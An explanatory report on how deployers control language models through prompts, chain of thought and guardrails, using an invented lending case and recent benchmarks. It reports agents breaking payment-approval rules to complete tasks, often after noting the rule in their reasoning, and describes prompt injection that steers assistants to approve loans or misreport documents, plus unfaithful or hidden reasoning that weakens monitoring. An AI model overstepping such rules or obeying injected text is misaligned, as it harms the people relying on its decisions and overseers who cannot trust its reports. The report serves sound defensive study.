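# Prompts, chain of thought and guardrails as controls on language models in high-stakes settings

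## The three controls and where they act

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, and other organisations, such as banks and hospitals, use them to answer questions, summarise records, draft letters and recommend decisions. These organisations are called deployers. Most had no part in the training, and they control the model from outside in three ways. They write instructions, called prompts. They have the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before its final answer. They also add guardrails, which are separate rules, classifiers or models that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block, change or escalate them.

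All three are output-level controls. They act on the text the model reads or writes, not on its weights (the numbers set during training) or the computation those weights carry out.

How well these controls work matters most in high-stakes settings such as lending, medicine and hiring, where a wrong output can do serious harm, the harm is hard to undo, and the law attaches duties to the decision. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms, and found that 54% of the financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. That share includes older statistical methods, so it overstates how often language models are used in lending.

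### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To choose the next token, the model runs a forward pass: it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends these through many layers of arithmetic, using its weights at each step. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. An operation called attention lets the activations at the last position draw on every earlier position, so that the final list of numbers, *h*, can reflect the whole text. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out, the model then gives each candidate token *i* a score

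z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i and b_i are weights that belong to that token. A second formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the deployer can often set. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453 and raises the probability of denying the request to 0.079, about four times its value at a temperature of 1.

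The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A 300-token letter takes about 300 forward passes. The weights stay the same throughout.

The random draw is the most obvious reason one input can lead to two different outputs. A deployer can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but the output usually still varies somewhat. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this effect can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark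 evaluation that ignores it.

Other possible causes are outside the question. The text around it may have changed because a database returned a newer record. The model may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may release a new version under an old name without notice, so a lender that tested its prompt in March may be running it on a different model in June.

Most of this variation changes only the wording. But each token becomes input for the next, so a single early difference can change everything after it. When the token that differs is the first piece of "approve" or "decline", the decision itself changes.

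### One application, from prompt to reviewer

In an invented case, a lender rents a language model and builds an assistant that recommends approving or declining loan applications and drafts the reasons sent to applicants. A woman applies for £15,000 over five years. The loan would bring her debt payments to 38% of her monthly income. Under its policy, the lender caps this share at 40% and looks more closely at anything above 35%, so her application is borderline.

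The first control on her application is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the lender places before every conversation. Here they contain the lending policy, a list of grounds that the assistant must not use, and the format of the letter. The model receives the system prompt as tokens, like all the text that follows it, so the prompt shifts the probabilities of later tokens but does not by itself rule any of them out.

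The user input comes next, which in this case is the application form with a free-text note from the applicant. The lender's software also retrieves documents, such as a credit report, three months of bank statements and the relevant pages of the policy manual, and pastes them into the same text. Some of this material comes from people outside the lender, and any of them could have planted a sentence telling the assistant to approve the loan. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

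An input guardrail checks the material before the model runs. *Guardrail Types*, NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrail software, distinguishes checks on the user's input (unsafe content, attempts to bypass the rules, off-topic requests, personal data to mask) from checks on retrieved documents. An input guardrail can be a small model with one narrow task. For example, *Fence* (2026) describes specialised models that screen for prompt injections and off-topic requests in a company's internal financial applications. In the invented case, the guardrail masks a remark about the applicant's health and finds nothing else.

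The model now writes its chain of thought. The lender has chosen a reasoning model. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good results), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. The model works out the 38%, compares it with the policy, and notes one missed card payment. This text is made of ordinary tokens and is not a recording of the model's activations, but it can affect the answer because later forward passes take the tokens as input.

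The lender may not even have the full text. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that customers who use the company's models through the API (the interface through which one company's software calls another's) pay for the raw reasoning tokens but cannot see them, though they can ask for a summary. The guide puts the hidden text at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so a summary leaves out a good deal.

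The assistant then answers with a recommendation to decline and a draft letter that gives the applicant's level of debt as the reason. An output guardrail inspects both. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual forms: lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, and a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable. A model that can run code or operate other software may also have a monitor that inspects each action and can stop it. The lender would need one if its assistant could enter decisions directly in the loan system.

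A guardrail can also rewrite a response or make the model try again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a deployed system can therefore behave quite differently from the model tested on its own. Test results for the model alone, whether good or bad, do not carry over to the lender's assistant.

The last step is a human reviewer, here a loan officer who has the file and can accept or overturn the recommendation and draft letter. Many products have no such step. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance classified 143 AI vendors by the most autonomous product each offered. For 21% of vendors, that product only advised a human, who made the decision. For 29%, it acted only with human approval, for 26% it acted unless a human stepped in, and for 24% it ran with no human involved.

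### What a deployer may want from a control

The lender could want four different things from these controls, and a control that achieves one may not help with the others.

A lender wants correct recommendations, meaning ones that follow its policy and identify the people who will repay. Prompts and chains of thought mainly serve this aim.

The lender also wants no prohibited outputs, such as a letter that discloses another customer's data or refuses credit on an unlawful ground. Guardrails are the main control for this, and their performance is described by two measures. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases a guardrail catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases it wrongly flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 draft letters break a rule. A guardrail with a sensitivity of 90% catches 18 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 sound letters, so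 nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. When violations are rare, even a good guardrail flags mostly acceptable cases, which someone then has to read.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) notes that, in security, a missed malicious request exposes the system to attack, while a blocked harmless one mainly makes the system less useful. Amer and colleagues take blocking more seriously, because the withheld information may be what someone needed to recognise a danger or challenge a bad rule. In the lender's case, blocking a letter leaves an applicant waiting for an answer.

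The third aim is true reasons. The letter should name what led to the refusal, and here two properties easily blur. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies the factors that caused the answer and how they did so. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask that a faithful explanation cover every causally important factor, though not every internal computation. (Some writers use the word for a different property, agreement between the output and the user's input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes.)

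The applicant's letter is plausible, since 38% is close to the ceiling. But suppose the assistant approves the same file when the lender changes only the postcode. This is a counterfactual test, which compares the model's answers to two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. A borderline file can flip by chance, so the lender would have to run each version many times. If the result holds up, the postcode helped cause the refusal and the letter left it out. Such tests are indirect. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

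Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can hurt people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a decision-support system's explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment as a result. Barez and colleagues, who hold that written reasoning is often unfaithful, had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 on law and finance, the central claims relied on the chain of thought to interpret the model. These groups are small and a language model did the classifying, but specialists evidently also mistake plausible reasoning for faithful reasoning.

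Finally, the lender wants a human who can catch errors. A loan officer with a few minutes per file and a persuasive letter in front of her may approve nearly everything, in which case her review would catch few errors. Amer and colleagues argue that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight, and that the people accountable for a system need the information, time and authority to challenge its results. How well a reviewer can catch errors also depends heavily on what the material she sees can reveal. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor, whether a person or another model, can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see, such as the chain of thought.

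### Why control stays at the level of text

Most deployers use models built by other companies. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other organisations adapt to their own tasks. OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of the firms, Google's at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. The Bank of England's older survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also found reliance on outside suppliers, who provided a third of the surveyed firms' AI uses. Nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, which Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* linked to this reliance.

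Renting a model largely determines which controls a deployer can use. The lender's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back, while the weights and activations stay with the provider. The lender can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon and add a guardrail next week. If it changes provider, it can keep both after testing them again. It cannot see the activations behind the refusal, so it cannot use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations.

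A deployer can get around this by running a model with published weights on its own machines, where it can record the activations and even alter the weights. In the Cambridge survey, 20% of financial firms used models from Meta and 15% used models from DeepSeek, both of which have released weights openly. The figures don't show how many of those firms ran the models themselves, since outside companies also host open models and sell access limited to text input and output. A firm that runs its own model needs the hardware, and staff who know what to look for in the activations.

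## Prompt engineering: how written instructions steer a model and how reliably

Prompt engineering is the work of writing and testing instructions for a model, such as the lender's system prompt.

### Why an instruction does not bind like code

A model trained only to continue text has no built-in tendency to carry out instructions. It might continue "Summarise this file" with a second request. Developers change this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the early work. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on more than 60 tasks phrased as instructions, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds that were not in its training. Ouyang and colleagues added demonstrations written by people and rewards based on human ratings. People preferred their model's answers to those of GPT-3, which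 had over a hundred times as many weights.

This training gives a model a strong tendency to follow instructions, but the instructions still work by changing the scores of possible next tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service model, "deny the request" had a score of −1.0 and a probability of 1.9%. If the deployer adds the line "never deny a request" and the score drops to −4.0, the probability falls to about 0.1%, and the model would still deny about ten requests in 10,000 conversations. A rule in code could delete that option before the random draw, which would make its probability exactly zero whatever the rest of the text contained.

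Some deployers combine written instructions with checks in code. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that turns bedside readings into short written summaries. The prompt supplies every number the summary should mention and instructs the model to add nothing else. The instruction makes invented numbers rarer, and ordinary code rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace back to the prompt. The code can't detect when the model has misinterpreted a correct number.

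### What deployers write

Most system prompts begin with a role and a scope, such as "You assist loan officers at a UK lender. You discuss loan applications only." Models stay within such a scope fairly well. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. When a system prompt limited the topics and a user asked for something else, the models stayed within the limit 97.1% of the time.

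Explicit prohibitions depend more on their wording. McCauley and colleagues worded the same restrictions in three ways and had users ask directly for a violation. Models followed the plainly stated restrictions 78.3% of the time. When extra clauses closed loopholes and told the model to ignore override attempts, that rose to 93.2%. A third version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored only 85.0%. The lower score may not mean more violations, because a model had to reproduce the refusal as well as respect the restriction to pass. Sweeping bans worked poorly. Models respected a ban on one named software tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

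Worked examples show the model a few inputs with the outputs the deployer wants. They help with things that are hard to describe, such as how much detail a lender's refusal letter should give. The model may also pick up accidental features of the examples. If every example ends in a refusal, the lender should check whether refusals have become more common.

A prompt can require a fixed output format with named fields, such as a recommendation, a reason and the policy clause that supports it. The main benefit is that ordinary code can check the result. The hospital system, for instance, switches to a fallback whenever a response departs from its three-sentence form. Deployers also format the prompt itself. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose prompt is divided with XML tags (labels that mark where a section starts and ends), and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all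 recommend them.

Deployers often paste source documents into the prompt and instruct the model to answer only from those. The lender does this with its policy manual, because what the model learned about lending in training may be out of date or come from another lender. *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who build simulated cases for healthcare training, says that the vague request "make a diabetes case" can lead a model to invent liver disease or an implausible recovery. According to the guide, precise prompts and more context reduce such inventions but may not eliminate them.

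An instruction to abstain gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing. A lender's prompt might include "If the documents do not settle the question, write REFER TO LOAN OFFICER." The lender has to measure both how often the model refers files it could have decided and how often it decides files it should have referred, because a model that refers every file is as useless as one that refers none. Many prompts also ask for step-by-step reasoning, mainly to improve accuracy.

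### How developers train models to rank instructions

Because the lender's instructions, the applicant's note and the credit report reach the model as one text, AI companies train models to give some sources priority over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces this instruction hierarchy to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, is system, developer, user, tool. "System" means OpenAI's own standing instructions, and "developer" means those of the company building the application, so the lender's system prompt ranks second. "Tool" means text returned by other software, such as search results or database records.

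Guo and colleagues define the rule exactly. Start with the set of all possible responses and go down the ranks. At each rank *i*, let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy that source's instructions. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any response remains, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

Lower-ranked instructions count only when they are compatible with everything above them. Suppose the lender forbids disclosure of its internal credit score, and an applicant asks for a reply in Welsh that includes her score. Because no permitted reply satisfies her whole request, the formula, taken literally, would discard the Welsh along with the score. A model therefore has to learn to follow the permitted part of a request, in this case by replying in Welsh without the score.

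Under this ranking, deployers and users can override OpenAI's defaults but not its smaller set of hard rules.

To teach the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with one high-ranking instruction, such as "answer only yes or no". A second model wrote lower-ranking messages that conflicted with it, and a short program rewarded the model in training whenever its response followed the higher instruction. They kept the tasks easy so that failures would come from misapplying the ranking and not from the difficulty of the task. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could earn rewards by refusing everything. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) instead takes two conflicting instructions and swaps which one comes from the system and which from the user, so that the model should follow a different instruction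 in each version.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports results for GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model. Its score on conflicts between system and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Two other measures fell slightly. A score for how well users like the answers dropped from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 0.71 to 0.66. The paper lists both declines in a table headed "No capability regressions".

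Compliance varies much more across the market. McCauley and colleagues found that models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time on average. They followed the user's task over conflicting instructions in a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. Without a conflict, the same models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding tests, so the conflict explains most of the failures. HiddenLayer, which ran the study, has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its team ran every scenario five times and found no disagreement between its automatic judges and 300 human labels.

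Results varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool text, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of them. A model that does well on one kind of conflict may also do worse on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool text. Resistance also varied by type of instruction. Models resisted attempts to extract or send out information 80.3% of the time but instructions to misreport a document's contents only 45.4% of the time, which is the more worrying result for a lender whose assistant summarises credit reports.

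The lender could state the ranking in its prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which this helped little, and suggests that it is hard to make models follow a ranking robustly without training. McCauley and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Average resistance to tool text was 63.4% without a warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one, although Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5% throughout. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and deployers add separate filters because no wording has removed it in every model.

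### Many instructions at once

Even when instructions don't conflict, a long list of them is hard to follow completely. If a model follows each of *n* instructions with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability p^n. For 20 instructions, that is about 82% when *p* is 99% and about 36% when *p* is 95%.

| Success rate per instruction | 5 instructions | 10 | 20 | 50 |
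|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% |

A lender's system prompt can easily contain 20 requirements, and a letter that breaks one of them may be a letter it can't send.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so the true share of fully correct letters could be higher or lower than it predicts. Failures may cluster on the same difficult files, which would make the share higher. At 99% reliability per instruction, the share could be as high as 99%, if all failures fall on the same letters, or as low as 80%, if no two fall on the same letter. At 95%, the range is from 95% down to zero.

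Instructions can also interfere with each other, so a success rate measured for one instruction alone may not hold in a longer list. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this with simple requirements that a program could check. They multiplied the success rates of ten instructions, each measured alone, and compared the product with how often models followed all ten. The prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average, but by only 2 when they used rates measured with the other nine instructions present. Most of the error therefore came from testing each instruction by itself. In a separate coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%.

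Those models date from 2024, and Harada and colleagues found that reasoning models did better, but the decline has not gone away. Kutomanov reviews a test that gave models up to 500 instructions to include particular words in a business report. The best of 20 models followed 68% of them. Eliav tested five models and found that once the list reached 80 rules, almost every response from each model broke at least one, however he presented the rules. Real system prompts mix formats, conditions and descriptions of tools, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of those in one collection.

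A deployer that uses another model to grade responses can miss failures to follow instructions. In a comparison by Harada and colleagues using ten instructions, a judge model rated 65.7% of responses as following all of them, while the program put the figure at 21.3%.

### Changes of wording and long conversations

A seemingly harmless edit may stop a prompt from working. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presented each task in several close variants, some paraphrased, some with a restructured requirement or a distracting addition. A model earned credit only if it succeeded on all of them. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% relative to the ordinary test, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of this drop is again due to compounding, since passing five variants is harder than passing one. Even so, a lender that has tested one version of its prompt knows rather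 little about how the next version will perform.

The order of items in a prompt also has an effect, which varies by model. When researchers gave models a list of words to include, GPT-4 was more likely to include the early ones and a small Llama model the late ones. Eliav found no format for the rule list that was best for every model.

Compliance also declines as a conversation gets longer. In SEQUOR, a test of 50-turn conversations that Kutomanov covers, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several. An earlier study with conversations of up to 20 turns found that repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. This suggests that much of the problem is retrieving instructions from far back in the text. A simple remedy is for deployers to resend the important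 rules with each turn.

Long instructions may not reach the model in full. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding assistant, warns that some instruction files load only in part when they exceed 40,000 characters. The model receives the beginning and a note to read the rest, and the later rules have no effect until it does.

### Instructions that conflict

The hierarchy settles conflicts between ranks, but a deployer can easily write instructions that conflict with each other. Suppose the lender's marketing team adds "keep letters under 100 words" to a prompt in which the compliance team has written "state every reason for refusal". If an applicant is refused on four grounds, the model may be unable to follow both instructions. The Claude Code handbook describes the same kind of conflict between a user's personal rules and a project's rules. Neither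 set overrides the other, and the model may follow either. The only dependable solution is for someone to read the whole prompt and remove the contradiction.

A less obvious conflict arises when a task can't be completed without breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents, models that carry out many steps using software tools, in 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. In one type of scenario, the agent had to make a payment that lacked a required approval. Sometimes the user stated the rule when assigning the task, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document that the agent had to consult.

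Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in an average of 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and 32.2% when it was in the document. Lee and colleagues then told the agents to complete the task and sent automatic reminders when the agents stopped, which raised the violation rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, so an ordinary instruction to finish the task was enough to cause those.

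When agents were instructed to persist, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in the text they received. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Models differed widely here too, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

The scenarios were deliberately harsh. No approver was available, so the assistant could comply only by stopping with the work unfinished, whereas a real employee's assistant could often ask for approval. But the comparison between the two positions is fair, because Lee and colleagues changed only where the rule appeared. The result gives the lender a good reason to put the 40% debt cap in the instructions themselves rather than rely on the policy manual that its software retrieves.

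### False details in clinical cases

Instructing a model to rely on supplied documents creates a problem when the documents are wrong. Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting false details in clinical cases to see whether models would elaborate on them as if true. They concluded that language models are highly vulnerable to such errors. Medical experts helped design the test and assess the answers, according to *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies.

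The review classes the test as one that does not mimic real use, because the misrepresentation was intentional. That is a fair reason not to treat a failure rate from such a test as the rate on a ward, but a less convincing reason to set the finding aside. Doctors introduce errors unintentionally when they copy old entries or mishear drug names, and the model receives the same kind of text as when an error is planted. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports a related failure, in which models tended to go along with illogical medical requests even when they had the information to recognise the error. It warns that simple mistakes in an input could prompt misinformation in the same way.

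A hospital might add the instruction "point out any detail that appears to be wrong". This can help when the detail contradicts something the model learned in training, for example if the named drug does not exist. It can do little about a plausible blood result that belongs to another patient. The usual instruction to use only the supplied record works against it, since the false detail is in the record. The hospital software described earlier would not catch the error either, because a wrong number that came from the prompt can be traced to the prompt.

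Checking a model's output against an outside source is a stronger measure. The hospital paper cites a related system in which mandatory web searches cut the overall rate of invented content from roughly 10% to 3% but made responses three to five times slower. A search could reveal that a drug does not exist, but not that a particular patient never took it.

### Prompts against gender bias in hiring

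Some deployers try to remove discrimination by telling the model to be fair. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) ran a large counterfactual test of this approach, putting different names on each of 120 real, anonymous résumés, five from each of 24 fields. One set had 25 typically male and 25 typically female names. The other had 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them".

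Seven models played the hiring manager and answered separate questions about how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire, and what to pay. Each question had four prompt versions: a baseline, one that asked for reasons, one that required the model to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and evaluate everyone fairly, and one with both additions. Most models received about 180,000 queries each.

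With the baseline prompt, the models generally favoured women in hiring. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, and they usually received higher ratings for their qualifications. Most models nevertheless offered women lower pay, though the overall gap was under three cents on the dollar.

Neither addition reliably reduced these differences, and the fairness statement sometimes increased them. With the pronoun names, GPT-3.5 showed no clear hiring gap at baseline (p = 0.26, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time). With the fairness statement, the p-value fell to about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. One Llama model became up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the modified prompts. The largest pay gap in any field, 89 cents for women to every dollar for men, also appeared with the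 fairness statement.

Asking models for reasons had the side effect of making them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and on whether the fairness statement was present. A lender that adds "explain your recommendation" to its prompt should check whether its approval rate has changed.

The study's bias score is built from p-values, which depend on the number of queries as well as the size of the gap, so with enough résumés a trivial difference would score as severe bias. The work also began as a 2024 thesis and covers older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so it is weak evidence of how large the gaps are in models employers use today. It does show that a sensible-sounding instruction can make bias worse, and that a deployer can find this out only by swapping the names on résumés and counting the outcomes. Some researchers try to reduce such bias by editing a model's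 activations instead.

### What a tested prompt achieves, and for how long

A well-tested prompt can make violations much rarer. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, a few additional clauses cut the average failure rate on direct requests from 21.7% to 6.8%, at almost no cost. That may be enough for a low-risk requirement, such as the tone of a letter, but a requirement that must hold every time also needs a check outside the model.

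Results apply only to the prompt and model tested. When McCauley and colleagues added the prescribed refusal to their strengthened restrictions, Qwen 3 235B's score rose from 70.6% to 82.0%, while DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Results can also differ between versions from the same developer. GPT 5.2 upheld the system prompt against users 90.8% of the time, compared with 98.3% for GPT 5.4. Even an improvement like this can cause problems, because the new version may follow a badly worded rule that the old one often ignored.

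The lender should therefore keep a fixed set of test files and run the full set whenever the model or the prompt changes. The set should include borderline applications, pairs that differ only in a name or postcode, long conversations, and documents that contain errors. The lender should run each file several times, and use the full prompt because Harada and colleagues showed that testing instructions one at a time is misleading. It should use code to mark the results wherever possible.

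The number of runs limits what the lender can conclude. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, 300 independent runs will still show no failures about 5% of the time. A clean result on 300 letters is therefore decent evidence that fewer than one in a hundred would break the rule, provided the test files resemble the real ones. To support a claim of fewer than one in a thousand, the lender would need about 3,000 letters with no failures. It should also ask its provider for a fixed model version and, if it can't get one, repeat the tests on a schedule.

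## Chain-of-thought prompting: what it does for accuracy

Asking a model to reason in writing began as a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested it by giving models eight sample questions whose answers included the working. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, solved about 57% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the sample answers showed the working, compared with 17.9% when they gave only the result. The technique helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they gave only the answer.

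Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and just added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. An OpenAI model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic test. Scores on commonsense questions showed no real gain. On one commonsense test, the model scored 54.8% with reasoning and either 12.7% or 54.3% without it, depending on the phrase used to request the answer, so a badly worded comparison prompt can make reasoning look much more useful than it is.

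Developers then built step-by-step reasoning into models known as reasoning models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) gives DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 as examples. With many current models, a deployer turns reasoning on or off in the settings and doesn't need to ask for it in the prompt.

### Why writing steps can help

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. This limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it has to produce a token.

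Suppose the loan applicant earns £2,500 a month, pays £650 towards existing debts and would pay £300 on the new loan. The assistant has to add the payments, divide by her income and compare the result with the 40% cap. If it must begin with "approve" or "decline", it has to do all of this before writing that first word. If it first writes "650 + 300 = 950", the sum becomes part of the input, and later passes can start from 950.

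*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers in three open models without built-in reasoning. The models could use up to 32 tokens for a direct answer on most tests, and up to 2,048 for an answer with a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with a chain of thought.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
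|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Direct answers became less accurate as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level. One would expect this if the written steps let the model get past the limit of a single pass. The 32-token limit could also explain the result, but models scored 69% to 95% on the two tests of knowledge under the same limit. Some of those high scores may come from questions the models had already seen in training. The study starts from a theorem about the limits of a single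 pass, but the theorem applies only to impossibly long prompts, so the support for the single-pass explanation comes from the measurements.

### Filler tokens

A chain of thought gives the model both intermediate results and more tokens over which to compute. To separate their effects, researchers replace the steps with filler tokens, such as rows of dots, that carry no information about the question.

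Early tests suggested that chain of thought improves accuracy through the content of its steps. Wei and colleagues had models write dots before answering, and the models scored about the same as when they answered directly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced existing chains with dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and also found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but the small models it tested needed special training to use the filler.

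Some newer models benefit without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the model's answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler before the question had no such effect. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained little or nothing.

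Filler dots can help because each one adds a position with its own activations, and the answer can draw on all of them through attention. This lets the model work on several parts of a problem in parallel. But a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer as the written number 950 does, so filler does not raise the limit on how many dependent steps the model can compute. This account fits Brauer and colleagues' measurements of activations, in which computation with filler looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions.

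Extra computation does not explain every gain, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found that filler text improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler differed by model and task. One model multiplied slightly better after Fibonacci numbers, while lists of animals or fruits cut its accuracy to near zero, partly because it stopped using the required answer format. In another test, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question. The model could not have been using those positions to work on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way.

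Models are still less accurate with filler text than with a normal chain of thought, so the content of the steps matters. But some models can do useful work that doesn't appear in the text.

### Large gains, small gains and losses

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words by a rule), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. On the broad MMLU exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

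Those results come from older models that mostly reasoned only when prompted. More recent studies compare the same model with built-in reasoning on and off, and some find gains well outside mathematics. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes, and reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model. *BrainBench* (2026) tested common sense, where the early studies had found almost no gain. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about what people mean in social situations, but lowered scores in several other categories.

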